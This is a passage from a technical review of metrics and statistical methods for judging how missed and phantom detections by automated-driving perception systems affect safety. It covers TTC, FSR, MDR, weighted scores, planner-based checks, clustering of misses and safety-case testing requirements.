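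None of these measures involves the vehicle's speed or brakes, so they leave open whether later braking would have helped.

### Adding up time in danger

Time to collision (TTC) is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the vehicle is closing on it. It is the time left if both keep their present speed, so it leaves out any later braking. Minderhoud and Bovy (2001) proposed two ways to accumulate it over a drive. Time-exposed TTC is the total time for which TTC stays below a chosen threshold. Time-integrated TTC also counts how far below the threshold it falls:

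time-integrated TTC = ∫ (threshold − TTC) dt, over all times when TTC is below the threshold

With a time-to-collision (TTC) threshold of 2 s, one second spent at a TTC of 1.5 s gives an exposed time of 1 s and an integrated value of 0.5 s². One second at a TTC of 0.5 s gives the same exposed time but an integrated value of 1.5 s².

A fixed TTC threshold suits some speeds better than others because the deceleration needed to avoid a stationary object is the speed divided by twice the TTC. At a TTC of 2 s, a vehicle travelling at 5 m/s needs to brake at only 1.25 m/s², while one travelling at 30 m/s needs 7.5 m/s², which is close to the most its brakes can deliver.

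Kaul and colleagues use an integral for phantom objects. Their False Speed Reduction (FSR) is

FSR = duration of the error × mean deceleration that the phantom would demand

The FSR is roughly how much speed the vehicle would lose by braking unnecessarily. For 19 seconds of one nuScenes drive, a phantom object stayed 20 to 25 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at about 8 m/s. The braking required to respond to it never exceeded 1.6 m/s² and averaged under 0.4 m/s², but the FSR was 7.2 m/s, almost the vehicle's entire speed.

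FSR can reverse a comparison based on counts. On nuScenes, a system using the tracker AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than one using the detector CenterPoint (36,239 versus 40,172). But AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer and required more braking, so their total FSR was about 60,000 m/s, compared with 40,000 m/s for CenterPoint.

### The hardest braking a miss would demand

For missed objects, Kaul and colleagues take the peak. In each missed frame, they calculate the constant braking that would avoid a collision if the vehicle began braking 0.3 s later. The Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the highest of these values over the whole miss. For a stationary object at distance R, the calculation in each frame is

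required braking = v² / (2 · (R − 0.3v))

For a moving object, the calculation also includes its speed and acceleration. The result is capped at 10 m/s², roughly the physical limit of braking on a dry road. Kaul and colleagues class an MDR below 2 m/s² as safe and one above 6 m/s² as an imminent danger. This fixed scale needs adjusting for slippery roads.

In one recording from the Argoverse 2 dataset, a detector missed a vehicle directly ahead for about 16 seconds. The required braking peaked at 2.4 m/s² in the first five seconds, while the gap was closing, and fell to zero as both vehicles slowed to a stop.

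MDR distinguishes individual misses better than detectors. Its average for missed cars ranged only from 2.01 to 2.53 m/s² across the systems and datasets, and every system had at least one miss at the cap. To tell the systems apart, Kaul and colleagues add up the MDRs of all missed objects. This sum has some of the same weakness as counting misses, because a hundred misses with an MDR of 1 m/s² give the same total as ten with an MDR of 10 m/s².

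The metric also depends heavily on which objects count as in the way. A preliminary filter, which doesn't use lanes or a map, admits any object that the vehicle might reach within five seconds. About 90% of the missed cars with a critical MDR on nuScenes were to the side of the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 m away. A stricter filter, which follows one predicted path for each vehicle, kept 2% of all missed objects, compared with 98% for the preliminary filter.

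This makes a comparison with TTC hard to interpret. Of 3,237 missed objects with an MDR above 3 m/s², 42% never had a TTC below 2 s. MDR may have identified dangers that TTC does not capture, particularly from braking objects. But if most of these objects were in another lane or on the other side of the road, it may have been correct not to flag them. Under the stricter filter, MDR also agreed much more closely with an older measure of required braking that leaves out the other vehicle's acceleration.

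### Why phantoms suit a sum and misses a peak

The harm from unnecessary braking accumulates over time. Each second of it slows the vehicle, holds up the traffic behind and annoys the passengers. A peak measure would rate the 19-second phantom as trivial because it never caused more than gentle braking.

By contrast, the vehicle can recover from a miss until the required braking exceeds what the brakes can deliver. A sum is therefore misleading for misses, as applying the FSR formula to them shows. If the vehicle reacts to the misses, the late gap scores about 6 m/s. A six-second gap at the start of the approach scores about 12 m/s, although the vehicle can still stop in time by braking at about 5 m/s². MDR ranks the two correctly, giving 4.9 m/s² for the six-second gap and the maximum of 10 m/s² for the late one.

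This division of labour fails in some cases. Kaul and colleagues describe one phantom that lasted 24 frames and required braking at 1.46 m/s², and another that lasted 3 frames and required 6.4 m/s². At two frames a second, their FSRs are 17.5 and 9.5 m/s, so the first ranks as worse. But for a driver following closely behind, a second and a half of nearly full braking is far more dangerous than 12 seconds of gentle braking. Evaluating phantoms therefore also requires a measure of peak braking, at least when there is traffic behind.

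For misses, the peak is the braking required during the miss, but the miss may have contributed little to it. If the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the automated vehicle is already braking at 6 m/s², one missed frame receives an MDR of about 6 m/s² even if it adds almost nothing to the braking required. MDR also doesn't reflect impact speed once it reaches the cap. The late gap leads to a collision at 1.5 m/s, but it gets the same maximum score as a miss that leads to a crash at motorway speed.

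### Weighting each frame by relevance

Another group of metrics keeps the usual counts of hits and misses but gives more weight to the objects that matter for safety. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes one such metric, first presented in 2020, which starts from standard detection and tracking scores. It predicts the movement of every object over slightly more than the time the vehicle needs to brake to a stop. A missed object is safety-critical if it would come closer than the RSS safety distance. The metric then multiplies the score by 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 or 0, depending on how badly a collision with the worst such object in the frame would injure someone.

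Their example is a KITTI frame with nine objects, in which they raised the speeds so that a collision would occur. The detector found five of the nine and made no false detections, so its precision was 100% and its detection rate was 56%. The safety score was 0 because one of the missed objects was a cyclist whom the vehicle would probably have killed.

Volk and colleagues also include a delay factor, which comes closer to describing compensation than the rest of their metric does. The factor is 1 if the system perceives an object within 0.1 s of its entering the critical area, and it falls linearly to 0 as the delay reaches the vehicle's braking time, v/a. At 15 m/s with brakes that deliver 8 m/s², that time is 1.9 s. The linear decline is chosen for convenience rather than derived from the vehicle's motion. The factor covers only the first detection, so a later gap does not affect it.

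Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, dropped the delay factor because it overlaps with the collision factor. They multiply each object's criticality, based mainly on TTC and the closest approach, by the severity of a possible collision. If c is the criticality of an object, and w is this product for a missed object and zero for a detected one, the score for object detection is

S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

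where the worst miss comes first. With ten fully critical objects, missing one of them lowers the detection rate to 90%. If a collision with that object would be fatal, the score falls to 1 − 16/28, or 0.43.

In one scene, the detector misses a car that approaches from the left at a junction and eventually collides with the automated vehicle. The safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames, while the F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. A statistical sensor model generated the misses, so the scene shows how the safety formula works more than how often real detectors fail this way.

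Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object three values between 0 and 1. The values depend on its present distance, how close it will pass if neither party changes speed or direction, and how soon that will happen. Each falls from 1 to 0 along a parabola as the distance or time grows. The object's weight combines them:

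weight = 1 − (1 − distance value) × (1 − passing value) × (1 − time value)

When objects are weighted, a missed object lowers the detection rate in proportion to its weight. One study compared nine detectors on nuScenes under 1,500 settings for the distances and times at which the weights reach zero. The ranking differed from the standard one in 1,425 settings with the loosest rule for matching boxes to objects, and in 567 with the strictest. The choice of detector can therefore depend on both the weighting and the settings chosen for it.

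The formula is awkward for braking. A car straight ahead has a passing distance of zero, so its passing value and weight are both 1, whether it is 8 m or 117 m away. A car that the vehicle is following at exactly the same speed has no predicted closest approach, and Ceccarelli and Montecchi set its last two values to zero. If the distance value reaches zero at 30 m, such a car 25 m ahead has a weight of only 0.31, although it could brake hard at any moment.

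### Asking the planner

A metric can also compare what the vehicle would do with and without the error. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) introduced planner KL-divergence, or PKL. They give a trained planner the true objects in a scene and then the detected ones. Each time, the planner returns probabilities for where the vehicle will be at each moment over the next few seconds. PKL adds up the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

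PKL = Σₜ KL( P(position at t, given the true objects) ‖ P(position at t, given the reported objects) )

The KL-divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A missed car behind a fence usually leaves the plan unchanged, so it adds nothing to the divergence.

Hoss points out that PKL does not count misses, so it needs no rule for matching reported boxes to objects. MDR does need such a rule, and Kaul and colleagues set the limit at 2 m. They acknowledge that a box 2.1 m off can therefore give an object a high MDR, although a real planner might handle the error.

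A large PKL means the plan has changed, but the change may not be dangerous. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) address this with SPARQ, a neural network that judges whether a plan is still safe once a missed road user is taken into account. To create training examples, they removed a road user from a recorded scene and had a planner propose paths through the scene without that road user. They then put the road user back and scored each path against a list of rules, the most important being to avoid collisions. The network learned to predict whether a path would be rated safe, risky or critical.

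On drives recorded in Las Vegas, SPARQ flagged 92% of the critical plans, and 72% of its warnings were correct. A more cautious method, which marks everywhere the missed road user could go, flagged 99%, but only 30% of its warnings were correct. SPARQ can evaluate about 256 plans in 0.024 s, so a vehicle could use it while driving and switch to a safer plan. But it needs the missed road user's possible locations as input, which requires a separate monitor to detect the miss.

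Chakraborty and colleagues score each plan as if the vehicle followed it to the end, and PKL also compares complete plans. Neither method accounts for the new plan that normally follows a tenth of a second later.

### The same two gaps under each metric

The table applies these metrics to the early and the late gap. In the recording, the vehicle braked normally throughout, and the detector's 20 misses were added afterwards. In the closed loop, the vehicle stops braking when the detector misses the car. All scores cover only the missed frames. For the planner, the table gives the distance between the positions planned with and without the car, three seconds after the first missed frame. This distance is a simplified substitute for PKL.

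| Metric | Recording, early gap | Recording, late gap | Closed loop, early gap | Closed loop, late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest gap | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Track initialization duration | 2.0 s | 0 s | 2.0 s | 0 s |
| Time-exposed TTC, below 2 s | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s | 1.4 s |
| Time-integrated TTC, below 2 s | 0 s² | 0 s² | 0 s² | 1.3 s² |
| MDR | 1.0 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² | 10 m/s² (cap) |
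| Ceccarelli and Montecchi's weight per missed frame | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance between plans | 4.5 m | 8.9 m | 4.5 m | 8.9 m |

The longest gap and the relevance weight do not distinguish the gaps at all. Track initialization duration gets them the wrong way round, since it counts only a gap at the start. (A benchmark that ignores cars more than 50 m away, as nuScenes does, would drop the early gap altogether and count the late one. That gives the right order, but only because the harmless gap happens to be the distant one.)

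In a closed loop, both TTC measures and MDR clearly identify the late gap. MDR also shows how close the early gap came to being hazardous, which a TTC score of zero does not. The early gap required only 1.4 m/s² of the 8 m/s² that the brakes can deliver.

The planner comparison ranks the two gaps correctly even on the recording, because the planner computes what the vehicle would do next. If the planned positions follow normal distributions with equal spread, the KL-divergence grows with the square of the distance between their means, so the late gap would score about four times as high as the early one. Checking the plan for a collision separates the gaps even more sharply. Without the stopped car in the planner's input, the vehicle in the early gap would drive 45 m in three seconds, well short of the car 117.5 m away. In the late gap, it would accelerate and reach the car after about 2.2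 s.

But this check would give the same warning if the detector missed the car in only the first frame of the late gap. The vehicle would then get a new plan 0.1 s later and stop where it should. Such a check helps find the moments when a miss would matter, but it must also account for how long the miss lasts.

### Why a recording cannot show compensation

On the recording, MDR rates the harmless gap as more than twice as bad as the late gap, which causes a collision in the closed loop. The formula is the same in both settings, but the recorded vehicle was already braking for the stopped car. It slowed from 2.57 to 0.57 m/s during the late gap, so the required braking fell. A vehicle that relied on the detector would have sped up to 4.57 m/s and ended the gap just over a metre from the car.

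The 16-second miss on Argoverse 2 shows the same effect in real data. Its MDR of 2.4 m/s² is only moderate on Kaul and colleagues' scale, but the recorded vehicle was slowing to a stop behind the vehicle the detector missed. If the recorded vehicle had relied on the detector alone to trigger braking, it would very probably have crashed.

Using recordings can also exaggerate an error. The largest FSR for a phantom car on nuScenes is 200 m/s (720 km/h), which is the cap of 10 m/s² applied for 20 seconds. The recorded vehicle did not brake for the phantom, so the calculation kept counting full braking long after a vehicle that had braked would have stopped.

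An evaluator can reduce the problem by feeding the recorded hits and misses to a simple simulated vehicle, as in the closed-loop columns of the table. This assumes that the detector would have missed the car in the same frames even though the simulated vehicle is in a different place. In the late gap, the simulated vehicle is several metres closer to the car than the recorded one, so the detector might have detected the car sooner. This can't be checked because the camera took no images from the simulated vehicle's position.

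### Do scores from recordings predict driving?

Several recent studies compared scores from recordings with results in closed-loop simulation. They tested planners and complete driving models, not detectors, so they are only indirect evidence about metrics for misses.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for systems that had been through both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The traditional open-loop score, which measures how far a planned path is from the one the human driver took, had no significant relationship with closed-loop performance among seven systems. A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, simulates each plan for four seconds and scores it on collisions, leaving the road, short TTCs, discomfort and lack of progress. Among eight systems, the NAVSIM ranking was close to the closed-loop ranking, with a rank correlation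 of 0.90, where 1 means the same order.

The collision part of that score predicted the closed-loop driving score weakly, with a correlation of 0.45, while progress along the route reached 0.83. The system with the best collision score on recordings came fifth of eight in closed-loop driving. Part of the reason is that all eight systems had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5, too close together to distinguish them well. The closed-loop test also penalises slow driving and running out of time, so a cautious system loses points without hitting anything. A metric that predicts this driving score poorly can therefore still predict collisions well.

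*iPad* (2025) tests 20 saved versions of a single planner rather than comparing different designs. Versions that scored better for collisions and TTC on recordings tended to drive worse in closed loop. The paper suggests that this is because the other vehicles in a recording follow their original paths whatever the tested vehicle does. They may therefore drive into it where a real driver would have braked. In a closed loop, other drivers' reactions can also prevent a collision.

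*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared 82 versions of a driving model. The best existing offline measure had a correlation of about 0.61 with the closed-loop driving score, and two measures that had done well in an earlier, simpler test reached only 0.22 and 0.56. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so averaging over all frames hides the few that matter. Giving more weight to errors in frames where the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69. Tests with small remote-controlled vehicles confirmed the general pattern, though on long outdoor routes a simpler error measure predicted the driving score better than the uncertainty-weighted one.

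In a 2023 study by Schreier and colleagues, the nuScenes Detection Score correlated better with closed-loop driving than other offline detector metrics did. The score is computed on single frames and does not account for gaps in detection. It may correlate well because detectors that miss less overall also tend to have fewer long gaps. If so, it would be least useful for choosing between detectors with similar miss rates. MDR and FSR have not yet had a comparable test. Kaul and colleagues recommend them for selecting errors to examine more closely, and leave checking the selected cases by hand or in closed-loop tests to future work.

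## How often will a hazardous run of misses occur?

How often a detector produces a long run of misses depends on both its miss rate per frame and how likely one miss is to follow another. If two detectors each miss 10% of frames, one can still produce runs of nine misses almost five million times as often as the other.

In the case study by Salay and colleagues, nine consecutive misses make the tracker lose a car. Suppose a detector watches a car continuously, misses it in 10% of frames, and each miss is independent of the last. For a run of nine or more to begin at a given frame, the detector must have found the car in the frame before and must miss it in the next nine:

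0.9 × 0.1⁹ = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is nine times in 10 billion frames. At ten frames a second, it happens once in about 3.5 years of continuous driving.

Now suppose that each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, while the overall miss rate stays at 10%. One miss in ten is then the last of its run, so runs end in 1% of all frames. Every run that ends has also begun, so runs begin in 1% of frames too. To reach nine misses, a run has to continue eight more times:

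0.01 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.0043

This is once in about 230 frames, or every 23 seconds. In general, if q is the overall miss rate and r is the probability that another miss follows a miss, runs of at least n misses begin at a rate per frame of

q × (1 − r) × rⁿ⁻¹

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average run | A run of nine or more begins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1.1 frames | Every 3.5 years |
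| 30% | 1.4 frames | Every 6 hours |
| 50% | 2 frames | Every 8.5 minutes |
| 70% | 3.3 frames | Every 58 seconds |
| 90% | 10 frames | Every 23 seconds |
| 99% | 100 frames | Every 1.8 minutes |

Even mild clustering changes the result enormously. In the last row long runs are less frequent again, but they last ten seconds on average.

### Why misses cluster

Consecutive frames are a tenth of a second apart, so whatever made the detector miss a car in one frame is usually still there in the next. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, give the examples of objects that reflect little light, strong gusts of rain and a low sun that blinds optical sensors. These effects typically last a few seconds. A car partly hidden behind a lorry also stays partly hidden until one of them moves far enough. The general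 weather changes over minutes or hours, and Berk and colleagues treat it separately, as a change in the overall error rate.

They describe clustering with a series of rates: how often at least one error occurs, at least two in a row, at least three, and so on. Each rate is the previous one multiplied by the probability that the run continues. Short runs are common, so a developer can measure the first few rates fairly quickly and may be tempted to extrapolate the rest.

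Assuming that the chance of another miss stays constant can lead a developer to greatly underestimate how often long runs occur. Suppose a detector misses ordinary cars in 5% of frames, independently each time, but one car in 1,000 looks so unusual that the detector misses it in every frame. After one miss, the chance of a miss in the next frame is about 7%. It rises to 32% after two misses and 89% after three, because by then the car is probably the unusual one. A developer who assumed that the initial 7% applied throughout would expect the detector to miss a car in all of the first nine frames in one approach out of 40 billion, when the true figure is one in 1,000.

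### From a miss rate to a crash rate

Salay and colleagues use such rates in the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), a template for safety arguments. ISCaP sets an upper limit on the probability that a given frame ends in a crash caused by misperception. The developer adds up the limits for all the scenarios analysed, plus an allowance for any that were overlooked. The allowance could be based on a catalogue of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles in the United States.

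Each scenario's limit is the product of the same three factors that Czarnecki and Kuwajima use: the crash rate given the pattern of misses, the pattern rate given the scenario, and the scenario rate. Because the pattern is rare, ISCaP divides its rate further by the conditions that affect perception:

pattern rate = Σ (pattern rate under a condition × share of the scenario under that condition)

The shares have to come from the scenario itself. For example, rain makes up a larger share of braking on slippery roads than of driving in general, so a developer who used the weather bureau's average would underestimate rain's share.

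When the vehicle approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h, the hazardous pattern is at least 14 misses in up to 55 frames. Salay and colleagues distinguish only two conditions, one of which is "crowded", meaning more than ten objects within 40 m. They measured the miss rate on single frames, added a margin for sampling error, and used the binomial formula to calculate the chance of 14 or more misses.

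| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with 99% margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Approaches with 14 or more misses | 1.15 in 100,000 | 206 in 100,000 |
| Largest plausible share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Together these give about one hazardous approach in 10,000. Salay and colleagues assume that every such approach ends in a crash and that the vehicle meets a stopped car every 500 m, so the limit is one crash per 5,000 km. No manufacturer could release a vehicle with that crash rate, but Salay and colleagues use the case study only to demonstrate the method and do not set an acceptable level.

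Crowded scenes account for 89% of the calculated risk because the sample contains only 67 crowded frames, with misses in three of them (4.5%). The detector missed cars slightly less often in crowded frames than in ordinary ones, so the 89% is not evidence that it needs improving there. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the limit would fall from 206 to less than one in 100,000. The sensible next step here is to collect more data.

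The margin is also too small because Salay and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution, which works poorly with only three misses. An exact calculation gives an upper limit on the miss rate of about 15% instead of 11%, so almost 4% of crowded approaches could contain the pattern.

A larger weakness is the assumption that misses are independent. If one stopped car in 1,000 is so unusual that the detector never finds it, at least one approach in 1,000 contains the pattern, which is ten times the calculated total. Yet such cars would raise the measured miss rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, far less than the sampling margin. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption suits typical cars but not unusual ones, and propose a separate formula for each. They also treat errors caused by rain as independent from frame to frame, unlike those caused by a car's reflective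 surface. Errors from individual raindrops may be independent, but Berk and colleagues list gusts of rain among the causes of clustering.

### Learning which conditions are unreliable

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that learns from data which conditions to separate and expresses them as rules a person can read. The researchers ran a camera detector, YOLOv5x6, on street images and recorded whether it missed anything in each one, along with the weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and sharpness. From 6,127 images, the software formed ten groups of similar conditions and found the detector unreliable in two of them, poorly visible city streets on clear nights and city streets on overcast days.

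The researchers excluded both groups from the conditions in which the vehicle may drive and built an ISCaP argument for the rest. They counted any single miss in the region ahead as a crash, although a crash in the stopped-car scenario requires 14 misses. Their limit was therefore 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, or about 18 crashes an hour at ten frames a second, which is about 2,300 times the limit of Salay and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from counting one miss instead of 14, though the detector and the images also differed.

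The monitor can also run in the vehicle and warn when conditions look unreliable. The researchers compared it with four alternatives on images that met the remaining conditions. The table gives shares of all the images tested, and only misses in the region ahead count as hazardous.

| Monitor | Hazardous miss, warning | Hazardous miss, no warning | No hazardous miss, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
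| Naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules (the proposed monitor) | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The researchers conclude that their monitor increased safety more than existing ones while keeping the detector available. In this test, however, it warned of none of the hazardous misses, and it kept the detector available because it hardly ever warned. They attribute the low gain to having already excluded the worst conditions, which left little to improve. Yet hazardous misses remained in about 0.5% of the images, and the neural network caught most of its own hazardous misses, though it also rejected three-quarters of the harmless images. With only about a dozen hazardous images in the test, none of these rates is precise. The readable rules may still help a developer choose conditions for a safety case, but the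 results give no reason to rely on the monitor as a safeguard while driving.

### Models of the time between failures

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, work backwards from a target mean time between failures (MTBF) for the whole vehicle, counting a collision as a failure. They estimate from German accident statistics for 2019 that human drivers on motorways have one accident with severe or fatal injuries every 130,000 hours. They suggest a target of one million hours or more for automated vehicles.

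A perception error counts in their model only if it changes the planner's safety decision, either by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or by preventing a necessary one. It is severe if the resulting collision could cause severe or fatal injuries. Collisions then occur at a rate of

collision rate = rate of severe perception errors × share of time in a dangerous situation

Oboril and colleagues calculated the share of time from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They looked only at vehicles following another in the same lane at 80 to 180 km/h, and only at missed objects. A situation was dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the gap would close within five seconds. Vehicles spent 19.9% of their time in such situations, so a million hours between collisions allows

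10⁻⁶ / 0.199 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe errors per hour

or one in 200,000 hours. Oboril and colleagues summarise this as an error rate below 10⁻⁵.

The formula requires errors and dangerous situations to be independent. On a wet motorway they may not be, since spray can hide the car ahead and also make its driver brake. The model also assumes that the planner itself makes no mistakes and that speed does not affect the miss rate. It bases its traffic on human driving, although an automated vehicle might keep a larger distance and get into fewer dangerous situations.

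The model counts every frame as a new situation, which is its most important simplification for runs of misses. Oboril and colleagues tested PointPillars, the lidar detector from the ISCaP case study, on 1.4 hours of recordings. They found three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total and counted these as 17 errors, or 12.1 an hour (the paper misprints this as 12.1 per second). From that rate, the model predicts a severe collision about every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss as one error would give a collision about every 2.3 hours. Neither estimate accounts for whether the vehicle could have braked after each miss, so both are probably much too pessimistic. Oboril and colleagues point out that their model gives the same error rate for a single miss of 500 frames as for a hundred misses of five frames, and they plan to include duration in later work.

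A rough calculation shows how much the clustering of misses matters. Suppose that only a run too long for the vehicle to compensate for counts as an error, and that such runs may begin at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour. At ten frames a second, a detector that misses 10% of frames independently meets this limit if the vehicle can tolerate runs of nine misses. If the detector still misses 10% of frames but each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, the vehicle would have to tolerate runs of 172 misses, or about 17 seconds. No vehicle approaching a stopped car could do that, so the developer would have to reduce the clustering.

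Pai faces the same difficulty with the warning system for taxiing aircraft. In limiting misses to 10% per image, Pai assumes that successive images of the same sign are independent. Pai accepts that they are not, but defends using the assumption to set the requirement, though not to check whether the system meets it. The finished system still has to pass a test with real image sequences.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) includes delays in detecting hazards. The simulated vehicle moves at random between eight states: fast or slow, at a junction or between junctions, and with or without a hazard that requires braking. When a hazard appears, the vehicle either detects it immediately or overlooks it at first and detects it late. The average delay ranges from 0.8 seconds in fast driving between junctions to 2.9 seconds in slow driving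 at junctions. An accident above 15 m/s counts as serious.

If the vehicle at first overlooks one hazard in 1,000 but otherwise drives perfectly, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours, about a year of non-stop driving, is 0.1%. The probability is about a tenth of that if it overlooks one in 10,000. If perception is perfect but the driving policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour during hazards, the probability is 1.2%. Popov and colleagues conclude that the probability of overlooking a hazard affects safety significantly, while the length of the delay has a negligible effect compared with failures of the driving policy.

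The conclusion about delay seems to contradict the physics of braking, but it follows largely from values they chose. They had no data on how often a late detection ends in an accident, so they tried several rates, the highest reported being one accident per 1,000 hours spent in that condition. At that rate, a hazard that lasts two more seconds after a late detection has about a one in two million chance of causing an accident. In the approach at 15 m/s, however, an interruption of 1.97 seconds at the worst moment leads to contact, and about 8.5% of delays with an average of 0.8 seconds would last longer than that. The model would need accident rates that depend on the vehicle's speed, distance and brakes to show whether delay matters.

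### How much testing does a rare pattern need?

If a hazardous pattern has a probability p per approach, the chance of not seeing it in N independent approaches is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when N is about 3/p. A developer who has not seen the pattern in N approaches can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that it occurs in fewer than about 3/N of all approaches.

A developer would need about 30,000 approaches without a hazardous pattern to confirm the ISCaP case study's figure of one in 10,000 directly. With a stopped car every 500 m, that means driving 15,000 km. Salay and colleagues needed only 1,546 single frames because they assumed independence. A limit of one in 100 million approaches would require about 300 million approaches, and dividing them by weather or vehicle type leaves fewer for each condition.

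Pai's numbers illustrate why failures should be counted per encounter with a sign rather than per image. By Pai's formula, 26,393 independent images are enough to measure the miss rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points. But the warning is allowed to fail in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations, and confirming that directly takes about 15,000 separate encounters with a sign, all without a failure.

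Berk and colleagues calculate how much driving is needed to show that a sensor makes at most one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours. Showing this with 95% probability takes 19.2 million hours without such an error. This is less than the 30 million hours given by the rule above because they use a Bayesian method whose starting assumption about the error rate favours low values somewhat more. The hours must also match the weather where the vehicle will drive, so if it snows 5% of the time, 960,000 of them must be in snow. They consider this infeasible in most practical cases.

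A system that passes a conventional statistical test at the 5% level can still have much more than a 5% chance of not being good enough. Berk and colleagues give an example in which only 20% of the systems tested are good enough, and half of those pass. Almost 30% of the systems that pass are not good enough, because so many of the systems tested were inadequate.

There can also be too little data on ordinary traffic. The highD dataset contains about 150 hours of recordings of thousands of vehicles, yet Oboril and colleagues found that its distribution of speeds still changed considerably with each recording they added.

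### Can developers measure whether sensors fail together?

Redundant sensors seem to reduce the amount of testing needed. Berk and colleagues consider three identical sensors whose combined output is wrong only if at least two err at the same time. If their errors are independent, each sensor can make one error every 20 hours while the system makes only one in 10 million hours. A test of 40 hours without an error would be enough to show this.

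But even a slight dependence between the sensors' errors removes most of that advantage. Berk and colleagues describe this dependence with a correlation coefficient, which for rare errors is nearly the same as the probability that one sensor errs when another does. In a system of three sensors that each make one error in 10 million hours, a correlation of 0.00001 makes joint errors about seven million times as frequent as they would be if the sensors erred independently, though still extremely rare. If the correlation is 0.0001, each sensor needs 5,900 hours of testing instead of 40.

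A test of 5,900 hours might be practical, but the developer first has to show that the correlation is that low. Berk and colleagues expect this to take more testing and leave the amount to future research. Their example suggests that, without further assumptions, it would again take about 19 million hours. The system in the example fails when two sensors err together, so counting joint errors amounts to testing the complete system.

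Developers can measure dependence between sensors much faster for frequent errors. A few hours in fog may contain thousands of frames in which the camera or the lidar misses a car, enough to show whether they tend to miss it together. If they do, they provide less redundancy than sensors with independent errors would. Even if they don't, the rare long runs of misses may still have a common cause that the short ones lack, such as a vehicle whose shape neither detector has learned.

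Popov and colleagues recognise a similar limit in their own model. By the time a fleet has driven enough to accurately estimate the model's probabilities for rare events, the accident count would give a more precise estimate of safety. They think the model is mainly useful earlier, when designers have to decide how many failures each part of the vehicle may contribute.
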